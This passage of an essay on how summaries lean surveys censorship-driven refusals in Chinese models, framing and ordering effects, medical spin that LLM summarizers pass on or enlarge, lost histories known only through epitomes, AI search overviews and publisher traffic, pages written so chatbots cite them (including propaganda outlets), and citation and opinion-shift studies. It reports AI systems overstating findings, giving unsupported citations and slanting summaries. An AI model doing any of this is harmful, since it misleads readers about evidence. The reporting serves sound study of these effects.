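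Gaps in training are harder to rule out. Pan and Xu point out that decades of online censorship have removed much of what people wrote about protests from the Chinese web. A model trained on what is left may contain little information about them, even if nobody sets it to withhold any. Companies outside China train on some of the same text. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated Chinese media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Noels and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when users wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but not when they wrote in the traditional characters standard in Taiwan. Since the companies were the same, the cause was probably the training text.

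Pan and Xu tested whether training text could explain their results. If it did, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, because it would be drawing on censored text. The Chinese models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. The two groups were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which makes poor engineering an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was the only one released before the 2023 Measures took effect. But it is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

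Other tests can show that a model had the knowledge it withheld. Qiu and colleagues found the missing topics in R1's reasoning. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify requests instead of carrying them out. The three that completed the task recognized that 95% of the purely critical requests did not try to organize anyone. When asked in English to help with such requests, the Chinese models had refused 42% of them, so the refusals did not come from confusing criticism with organizing.

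Outsiders can sometimes also tell at which stage the content was cut. In *InfoOps Bench*, the company behind Kimi K3 blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China before they reached the model, and returned an error. That points to a deliberate filter. When R1 itself declines to answer, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, think the likely cause is design choices made during training or tuning.

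Researchers who can download a model can also examine its internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in R1, and another in the Chinese model Qwen3, that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government. It also sets out a way to measure the pattern's effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. Such work can show that a leaning is in the model rather than in a filter around it, but not whether the leaning came from an official, a cautious engineer or newspaper articles in the training data.

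Companies can also carry out an order by keeping material out of the training text, which leaves no difference to find. Under the Chinese standard, companies should not collect text from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and should filter all other text before training. A model trained without any report of a banned protest has nothing to suppress, so its reasoning would contain no trace of the cut, whereas Le Breton left 284 pages of proofs.

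Sometimes even specialists can only guess why an AI model refuses a request. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They think the reason may be nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong.

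## Order and wording: how an accurate summary can still lean

Two summaries can contain the same facts and still favour different sides. The most even-handed summary of the bus strike gives three facts: drivers' pay has fallen 9% after inflation, police arrested four pickets after a fight at the depot, and a judge ordered pickets to stay 50 metres from the gates. In that order, they describe a pay dispute that escalated. If the arrests come first and the pay comes last, the summary reads more like a crime report, and the fall in pay sounds like an excuse.

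Word choice can have the same effect. If the four pickets all drive buses, "police arrested four bus drivers" is just as accurate, but many readers would probably feel more sympathy for them. This is framing, which means emphasis and word choice that favour one reading of accurate facts.

### Where to put theology

Gessner listed writers in his 1545 catalogue alphabetically by first name, which favours nobody except perhaps those whose names come early in the alphabet. Three years later he added a second part, the *Pandectae*, which sorted books by subject. Crippa and Araujo list its 21 classes, which begin with grammar, dialectic and rhetoric, continue through subjects such as astronomy, history and law, and end with medicine and theology.

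Possevino's *Bibliotheca selecta* began with sacred history and went on to the branches of theology. Religion took up eleven of its eighteen books. Law, philosophy, medicine, mathematics and poetry came in the second volume, where Possevino ranked them in descending order and argued that they depended on theology.

By itself, a subject's position in a list is weak evidence of how much the compiler valued it. Gessner put theology last, but he may have meant it as the summit of learning, since students learned grammar long before theology. Possevino's scheme is easier to interpret because he also gave religion most of the space and stated that other subjects depended on it.

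The *Encyclopédie* had a third arrangement. Its large foldout chart divided knowledge among three mental faculties, with history under memory, philosophy under reason and poetry under imagination. As *How Diderot's Encyclopedia Challenged the King* (Curran, 2019) explains, Diderot took this plan from Francis Bacon but changed it. Bacon had kept theology outside the three faculties. Diderot put religion under reason, which implied that readers could judge it as they would any other branch of philosophy.

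The work's earliest critic, the Jesuit Guillaume-François Berthier, complained that Diderot had stolen the chart from Bacon without proper credit, but he did not object to religion's new place in it. If a hostile priest could study the chart closely enough to spot the borrowing and still not protest at this change, ordinary subscribers probably didn't notice it either.

### Diderot's cross-references

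The chart had little effect on the order of the articles, because the editors printed all 74,000 of them alphabetically. An article on a sacred Catholic subject could therefore appear next to one on making brass. Curran argues that the editors chose alphabetical order, which seems neutral, partly because it left them free to use cross-references to guide readers. About 23,000 articles had at least one cross-reference, and there were almost 62,000 in total.

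Many cross-references sent readers to a related subject, as hyperlinks do. In the article "Encyclopédie", which appeared in the fifth volume in November 1755, Diderot explained that they would also set ideas and principles against each other. He added that they would "secretly overturn some ridiculous opinions that one would not dare insult openly" (quoted in French in Rioux-Beaulne, *Aller-retour*, 2005). He wrote that an impartial author would use them to confirm as well as to refute. The eventual aim was to change the common way of thinking.

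For example, according to *A Diderot Pictorial Encyclopedia of Trades and Industry*, the article on Belbuch and Zeombuch, gods of the Vandals, refers the reader to the articles on immortality and the soul. A censor could read all three and find nothing false or forbidden. But a reader who followed the reference would go straight from a dead superstition to a Church doctrine, and might compare them.

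Oddly, Diderot announced his secret method in the fifth volume of the book that used it, but without marking where he used it, much as Bowdler announced his cuts. Readers of that volume knew to look for such references, but someone who just wanted to know about the Vandals did not. Most of the 62,000 references probably had no hidden purpose, which made the others harder to spot.

A cross-reference also worked only if the reader was willing to follow it, which might mean fetching another heavy volume. An AI summarizer can put two facts next to each other, so the reader gets the comparison without doing anything.

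### Early and late in a model's input

A summarizer also receives its material in some order, such as the order of search results or of paragraphs in an article. Models tend to favour what comes early. One likely reason is that in most language models, the internal representation of each word can draw on earlier words but not on later ones, so the first paragraph can influence how the model represents everything that follows. Training probably adds to this tendency, because news reports and many other texts put the main point near the top.

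In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how much LLM summaries lean toward the beginning of a text, but did not test why. Four models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The researchers cut each text into thirds and scored how similar the summary was to each third. GPT-3.5's review summaries had average similarity scores of 0.848 for the beginning, 0.826 for the middle and 0.825 for the end. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 7.6% of review summaries and 4.0% to 6.1% of interview summaries were clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle.

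These effects are small, and the beginning may have deserved the extra attention, since an interviewer normally starts by introducing the guest and the subject. The lean would matter more for a product review that opens with two paragraphs of praise and only then reports a battery fire. But the end of a text is not always at a disadvantage. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models answered questions more accurately when the answer was in the first or last of several documents. If the same holds for summaries, pages in the middle of the search results are at the greatest disadvantage.

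One attempted remedy is to summarize each third of a document separately, then join the three summaries at equal length. This stops the beginning from dominating. But it also treats each third as equally important, which is a poor fit for a news agency report, where the least important material comes last.

### Before or after the reviews

People are also sensitive to order, including whether they see an AI summary before or after the material it summarizes. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 278 American adults, who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first read the product description. Then a randomly chosen group read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, while the rest read the reviews before the summary. After each step, participants rated their opinion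 of the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

The summaries came from Amazon. For each one, the researchers wrote a version with the judgments reversed, so a camera that customers found easy to use became one that many found difficult. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries with positive and negative reviews.

On average, participants' opinions moved 0.64 points toward the AI summary. The shift was about 0.89 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after. The table shows positive and negative summaries separately, with figures calculated from the regression in *First Impressions* for a participant whose previous opinion was average.

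| AI summary | Shift toward it when read before the reviews | Shift toward it when read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Positive summaries may have had less effect because sellers write product descriptions to make people like the product, so many participants probably had a good opinion of it already.

The customers' reviews moved opinions about equally whether participants read them first or second, which suggests that coming second does not in itself weaken a text's effect. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants also moved further toward the reviews, and several wrote that they trusted people over AI. But participants seem to have underestimated the AI's influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, though it had moved their opinions more in about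 27% or 28%.

Participants had no money at stake, and real summaries are seldom so one-sided. Participants also had to read the reviews, which partly corrected their first impression. Amazon and Google usually put the AI summary at the top, and a shopper in a hurry can stop there. Page designers therefore influence how much a summary matters, even without changing its wording.

### One trial result in three wordings

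A writer can also make a claim weaker or stronger without changing the facts. In the *Encyclopédie*'s article on Ansico, an African kingdom, Diderot repeated another dictionary's report that its people considered it an honour to be eaten by their king. He then remarked that the more extraordinary a story is, the more witnesses it needs, and that travellers tend to exaggerate. As Rioux-Beaulne points out, readers finish the article knowing only that these people live somewhere in Africa and may be cannibals. In other articles, Diderot cast similar doubt with the words "it is said that".

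Researchers have studied the effects of wording most carefully in medicine, where they can compare what authors write about a trial with its numbers. One trial gave 400 women with advanced breast cancer either treatment A or treatment B. The median time before the cancer progressed was 5.4 months with A and 3.4 months with B. These medians make A look clearly better, but a median depends only on when half the patients in a group have got worse. Over the whole trial, the rate of progression with A was 0.92 times the rate with B, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so A might plausibly cut the rate by up to 26% or raise it by up to 14%.

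Each of these sentences describes the result accurately:

1. Women on treatment A went a median of two months longer before their cancer progressed, although the difference was not statistically significant.
2. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the treatments in how long women went before their cancer progressed.
3. The trial could not establish whether treatment A holds off the cancer for longer than treatment B.

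A patient who reads the first sentence may well ask for treatment A. After the second, she may think the two are equally good, because "no significant difference" is easy to read as "no difference". The third makes it clearest that nobody knows yet whether one treatment is better.

The published abstract went further than any of them. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it with the drugs' names hidden. Its conclusion was that A was "at least as effective as" B, but finding no clear difference does not show that there is none. Researchers later rewrote the abstract to remove the overstatement, concluding that A "was not more effective". Strictly, that is also too strong, because the interval includes a 26% reduction.

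### How often abstracts overstate results

Medical researchers call this kind of overstatement spin. When a trial's main result is not statistically significant, authors use spin to stress the treatment's benefits or distract readers from that result. They can do this without reporting a false number, for example by emphasizing a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients, or by claiming without support that two treatments are equivalent. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* lists all of these techniques.

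Boutron and colleagues counted how often authors do this in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). Of 616 trial reports published in December 2006, 72 had a main result that was not statistically significant. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 42 of these (58%), and in 17 of the 72 (24%) it discussed only how well the treatment worked. Spin appeared in 50% of the full articles' conclusions, but with so few articles the difference could be due to chance. A later count in cardiology, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin somewhere in 57% of 93 abstracts.

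Spin in an abstract may sway even doctors. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron et al., 2014) describes a randomized trial with 300 clinicians. Half read an abstract of a cancer trial with the original spin, and half read a version rewritten without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 and the second at 2.9, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect may be considerable or almost nothing.

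The clinicians who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 versus 5.1). Some of them apparently sensed that something was wrong, but on average they still thought better of the treatment. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news*, 900 patients and caregivers read news stories about treatments, and those who read the versions with spin also expected more benefit.

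The clinicians' ratings don't isolate the effect of wording, however, because the two groups also read somewhat different facts. The people who removed the spin sometimes added results that the authors had left out. In the breast cancer abstract, they added the share of patients who had died, which was 35.4% with treatment A and 33.5% with B.

### How models handle overstated results

Yun and colleagues gave the cancer abstracts from the clinicians' trial to 22 language models and asked them the same question about benefit. On average, the models rated the abstracts with spin 3.38 points higher, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. Every model was more affected by spin than the clinicians were, though models may use more of the scale than a cautious oncologist does.

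The models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language at a ten-year-old's reading level. When three models rated those summaries, the treatments still appeared 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial if the original abstract had contained spin. No people rated the summaries, so it isn't clear that patients would get the same impression. Yun and colleagues also could not tell whether the models had added to the spin or only passed it on.

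The models could often recognize spin. When the researchers asked directly whether an abstract contained it, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% right. But even models that recognized spin well gave inflated ratings. When the researchers asked the models to look for spin before rating the benefit, the gap shrank from 3.38 points to 1.14. In a second test, on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, spin had a smaller effect to begin with, and this remedy worked less well.

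Whether a summarizer should remove an author's spin may depend on what the reader wants to know. Someone who asks for a summary of an abstract may want to know what its authors claimed, and Zwinger would have told the compiler to copy those claims in good faith. Someone who wants to know whether the drug works needs a correction. Peters and Chin-Yee, who studied overly broad conclusions in AI summaries of research, chose faithfulness to the source as their standard. A summary that repeats an exaggerated claim fully meets that standard but fails the one used by Yun and colleagues.

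### How models change what they summarize

Models can also add framing that was not in the source. Alessa and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label reviews, news interviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative, then counted how often a summary's label differed from its source's. For reviews, the label differed in 14.5% to 16.0% of the summaries by three of the models and in 34.5% of those by the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For news interviews, it differed in 21.9% to 26.2% of the summaries.

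A changed label is a crude measure of framing, so those rates may be less alarming than they sound. Most of the changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions, and hardly any were between positive and negative. GPT-3.5, for example, turned 8.6% of the interviews from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral. Some of these may have been borderline texts that the labelling model could have put in either category.

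For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 7.4% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 21.2% of Phi-3-mini's. Alessa and colleagues conclude that models downplay praise. But most Amazon reviews are positive, so this change could be the most common even if models toned down praise and criticism at the same rate. The results don't clearly show a built-in value.

Peters and Chin-Yee have better evidence of a lean. They looked for three kinds of change. In the first, a finding about particular patients becomes a general statement about a treatment or a group. In the second, the past tense becomes the present. For example, coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats becomes coffee "does not significantly increase" them. In the third, a description becomes advice. One paper said its results supported using the Mediterranean diet in patients who already had heart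 disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it a "preferred dietary approach".

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broader or narrower conclusion than the original when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

| Model | Broader than the original | Narrower than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 |
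| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 |

Carelessness alone should have led the models to narrow conclusions more often than they did. Some imbalance is natural in any shortened text, because losing a qualification is easier than inventing one. But expert summaries of medical articles did not differ significantly from the articles in how broad their conclusions were, and Claude 2, an older model, narrowed 13 conclusions and broadened 10 in a larger set of 200 abstracts.

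Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broadened conclusions more common overall, but not for every model. The number rose from 29 to 67 for DeepSeek and fell from 14 to 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Many of the changes were probably harmless, since people normally talk about science in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that general statements are often justified and easier to understand, and they did not check whether the evidence supported the broader versions. But some summaries changed more than the tense. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at two particular doses and without an effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses and the 26 weeks,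 so a parent who read only the summary could not know how short the trial was.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and several in the framing study were small even then, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems people use now. But the training pressure behind those rates may remain, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still penalized expressions of doubt.

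Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers have their systems add a hidden instruction to report a study's results in the past tense. This would be an easy improvement for summaries of single trials. It would work badly for a review of the evidence on smoking, because "smoking caused lung cancer" could imply that it no longer does.

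## When the summary replaces the original

A reader who suspects that a summary is slanted can compare it with the source. The parent who read about the diabetes drug in an AI summary could have found the trial's length in the abstract. This check fails if the source no longer exists or nobody opens it. It also fails, less obviously, if someone wrote the source to suit the summarizer.

### Histories that survive as summaries

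Around the time of the emperor Augustus, Pompeius Trogus wrote a world history in 44 books, all now lost. Readers instead have an abridgment by Justin, a Latin writer whom scholars place anywhere from the second century to the fourth. Justin wrote in his preface that he had selected what was most worth knowing and left out whatever was neither enjoyable to learn nor useful as an example.

Short tables of contents for Trogus's books also survive, so scholars can see some of what Justin cut. Trogus's tenth book covered revolts by Persian governors against King Artaxerxes II. Justin left out the revolts and told how the king's son plotted with fifty of his brothers to kill their father. Someone with only Justin's version would probably think the king's troubles were mostly with his family.

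Livy's history of Rome ran to 142 books, of which 35 survive. Brief ancient summaries, the *Periochae*, exist for almost all the others. The summary of Book 135 is a single sentence that mentions wars in Thrace and Spain and the defeat of an Alpine people, while Livy's surviving books average roughly 15,000 words. Historians can at least compare the summaries of the surviving books with the full text and learn the summarizer's habits, which they can't do for Justin.

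Photius, a ninth-century scholar who became patriarch of Constantinople, wrote roughly 280 notices of books he had read. Some are a few lines long and others are detailed summaries. About half of the works he described no longer exist. He often judged an author's style and religious views, so modern readers know several lost writers largely through accounts shaped by his preferences.

### Did the short versions cause the losses?

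Francis Bacon called epitomes the "corruptions and moths of history" and accused them of eating away many excellent works. The argument has some force, because before printing a book survived only if someone kept paying to have it copied. A buyer who could get Justin's one-volume epitome of Trogus had little reason to pay for all 44 books of the original history. More than 200 manuscripts of the epitome survive, but none of the original.

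But many ancient books disappeared without an epitome to replace them. Cato's history of early Rome is lost, and scholars know of no short version of it. Valerius Maximus's collection of memorable deeds had two ancient epitomes and still survives in full. In Livy's case, the timing doesn't fit very well either. In the first century, the poet Martial joked about a huge Livy squeezed into a small parchment book, which may have been an abridgment, but in 401 the senator Symmachus could still promise a friend the complete work.

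Photius supplies the best evidence in defence of summaries. When he read Memnon's history of Heraclea, a Greek city on the Black Sea, he could find only Books 9 to 16. The rest had apparently become unobtainable before he wrote his summary. The eight books he found have since been lost too, and his summary is most of what is left of the history.

Nobody recorded why copyists stopped copying a particular book, so the dispute has no firm answer. Very long works were probably at risk anyway. An epitome may have increased the risk by drawing away some buyers, while also ensuring that something would survive if the original was lost.

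### How many people still click

Many web pages depend on visitors for advertising and subscription income. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to result pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

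Google objected to the "flawed methodology" and called the searches unrepresentative, as PPC Land reported. A more specific concern is that AI summaries appear mostly for questions and long queries, which people might resolve without visiting another site anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, adjusting for the form of the query and each person's habits. The odds of clicking on a result were still roughly half as high when a summary was present. They caution that this can't prove the summaries caused the difference.

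Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment in which over a thousand Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of that group noticed no change or weren't sure.

| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
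| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The table covers only searches where Google produced an Overview. On the remaining searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups behaved much the same. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. Agarwal and Sen later put the drop at 39.8% and reported that links inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

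Google produced Overviews for about 42% of the searches, so the loss over all searches works out to about 15%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) independently estimated that visits to English Wikipedia articles also fell by approximately 15%, according to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

Participants were about equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw Overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the experience. A kinder reading is that people who saw Overviews were just as satisfied after doing less work. But satisfaction is a poor guide here, because someone who has read a slanted summary of the bus strike may still be satisfied with it.

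Not everyone checked sources before AI, either. Even without Overviews, more than half of those searches led to no outside site. And people who click a link aren't necessarily checking the source, because they may just want to read more.

Google recently began giving website owners figures on clicks from its AI features. It says that half of the sites that appear in those features daily get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026) found in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that this was not true of most of the sites he checked, though he notes that they aren't a fair sample. All of them appeared in AI results more often in the second of the two periods he compared, but the click-through rate fell on most. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that one site tried opting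 out of the AI features and estimated that they had been supplying 21% of its clicks from Google.

Southern also describes a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings. Google's new reports count only the clicks that AI features bring in, so they can't show how many visits the summaries prevented.

Some publishers are in trouble. Xu and colleagues found advertising on more than half of the pages that Overviews cited, and they mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. Justin's epitome could similarly reduce demand for Trogus's history, but Trogus was long dead and had nothing more to write. A summarizer that takes readers from a living publisher may affect what that publisher can afford to report next year. But publishers can sell subscriptions or license their work, and some can run the summarizer themselves. *Breaking News Out of the Filter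 Bubble* (2026) reports that when the Washington Post tested AI answers in its own site's search, each citing up to five of its articles, the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse.

### Articles written to be condensed

*Reader's Digest*, which DeWitt and Lila Wallace founded in 1922, began by condensing articles from other American magazines. In the 1930s it started to commission articles, give them to other magazines to print first, and condense them as though it had found them there. The other magazines got free material and the writers were well paid, so few of them had reason to complain.

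In February 1944, *The New Yorker*'s editor Harold Ross and his colleagues told their contributors that the *Digest* could no longer reprint anything from the magazine. They complained in their letter, which Time's *UnDigested* quotes, that the *Digest* had "started out as a reprint magazine, but grew into something quite different" and was beginning to generate a considerable part of what American magazines printed. At the time, *The New Yorker* sold about 205,000 copies and the *Digest* about 8 million in the United States alone.

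John Bainbridge's *Little Wonder* (1946), a critical book about the *Digest*, includes a count of 1,718 articles from 1939 to 1943. Only 682 were genuine reprints. The *Digest* had placed 720 in other magazines first, and the other 316 were written for its own pages.

A suspicious subscriber who looked up the original of one of those 720 articles would have found it in another magazine, and the condensed version might have matched it perfectly. The subscriber would have concluded that the *Digest* was a faithful summarizer, without learning that it had also chosen the subject and paid the author. Checking a summary against its source can expose bad cuts but not the summarizer's role in commissioning the source.

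### Pages written to be cited

AI companies don't usually commission the pages their systems cite. Publishers guess what the systems will pick up and write accordingly, which marketers call answer engine optimization. Ruth's union could publish a page headed "Why are the bus drivers on strike?" and put the 9% fall in pay in its first sentence. If a chatbot used the page, Karl could follow the citation and find the summary accurate.

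Some evidence suggests this works, at least for getting cited. In *GEO* (2024), Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how much of an AI answer drew on each. Adding quotations, statistics or references increased a page's share by roughly 30% to 40%, while keyword stuffing did little. These gains came from changing one page at a time, and if every page on a subject added statistics, their shares couldn't all grow.

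Whether citations then bring readers is a separate question. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) notes that a site's visits from ChatGPT may multiply after a rewrite because more people are using ChatGPT. It uses server logs and a control on the same website to subtract that growth, and reports a cautious range instead of the raw multiple. The study was not a randomized trial, because the changes were a product decision. It also found that targeted rewriting need not hurt a site's position in ordinary search.

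Publishers have written for search engines for decades, so the practice is not new. Much of it is harmless. A clear answer near the top of a page, for example, helps human readers. But anyone can use the same techniques. Lawfare describes state propaganda outlets that imitate real news media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. The man behind the Ballot Brief got his site into many chatbots' election answers without any government's help. Unlike the *Digest*'s editors, the companies behind those chatbots did not plan this and may not want it.

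### Whether the citation supports the claim

Readers who do click on a citation need it to lead to the right page, but an early test suggested that it often didn't. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

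The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Their answers seldom indicated uncertainty, and some tools gave made-up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. Paid versions gave confident wrong answers more often than free ones did. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations. But the systems date from early 2025, and tracing an excerpt to its source is a different task from citing pages just used to write an answer.

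Xu and colleagues tested that second job on a much larger scale. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The result was that 11.0% of the claims, about one in nine, lacked support:

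| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the source describes a flyby |
| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, when one source gives 2023 |

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and Google told NPR that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages. The 11% is also probably too high, because weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers captured them, and they didn't collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The rate was also below average for Overviews on health (about 5%) and politics (about 6%).

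For a reader checking an answer, the share of fully supported Overviews matters more than the share of supported claims, and only 42% of Overviews were fully supported. A typical one made 12 claims and cited eight pages, so finding an unsupported claim could mean reading all eight. The credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the claims had support, so it gave readers little help.

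An AI summarizer's answers can become more accurate while its citations get worse. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches through Google twice, once with Gemini 2 and once with Gemini 3. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the benchmark contained errors, which could affect the accuracy scores more than the check against the linked pages.

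These tests check only the claims a summary contains, so Ruth's three facts about the strike would score 100%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of Overviews on baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards. A reader could verify every sentence in such an answer without noticing that a warning was missing, unless the cited page included it.

### When the summary is safer than the links

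Going back to the sources does not always help, because they may be worse than the summary. In July 2026, NPR tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false propaganda stories from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots failed less often. For each story, the researchers asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

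The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse. They debunked most of the stories but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Results varied widely by product, with Google's Overviews debunking most of the stories they addressed and Microsoft Bing's summaries failing to debunk most of theirs. Google replied that such queries are rare and that many of the summaries counted as failures gave useful context and links.

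The scoring was generous to search engines, which passed if they returned one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, even if a hurried reader would never reach it. The chatbots scored higher despite this, so their lead is probably real, but the summaries' lower scores are harder to interpret.

Chatbots can also do some checking that readers would struggle to do alone. ChatGPT flagged that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR of cases where a chatbot found the only article exposing a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

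But some answers still require readers to look further. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*. It mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. *Le Point* had never published the story, which came from a fake video that used the magazine's name.

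## Do summaries change what people believe?

A slanted summary does little harm if readers ignore it or forget it by the next day. Clinicians thought somewhat better of a cancer treatment after reading an overstated abstract, and shoppers' opinions of a camera moved toward an AI summary of its reviews. But people may hold their views on political questions, such as strikes, more firmly than their opinions of consumer products.

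Researchers usually report changes of opinion in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose a summary moves the average answer by 0.2 standard deviations, and answers follow a bell curve. If you picked one person who had read the summary and one who hadn't, the reader would be further toward the summary's side about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

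### The Seattle General Strike in four versions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a 1968 campaign by student groups for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

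Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and the rest read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to write the default version as a historian and teacher. For two other versions, they used survey data to give the model liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI versions were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

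| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers' opinions by an average of 0.10 points, equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full point and the rest not moving. The effect is small, but it occurred even though nobody had asked the model to persuade readers.

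The effect of the default summaries is also the least certain of the three. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, these summaries had no significant effect in any group. Smaller groups make an effect harder to detect, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within the groups. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives, perhaps because the instruction went against the model's own leaning and produced less convincing text.

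The experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which has its own leanings, so it doesn't show which gave the fairer account. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries also tended toward a liberal framing of many similar events, including anti-union protests. But they tested readers on only two events and one model, and questioned them right after they finished reading.

### One-sided summaries of a balanced page

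A history summary stands alone, whereas a search engine shows its AI summary alongside other results that might correct it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether those results do correct it. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

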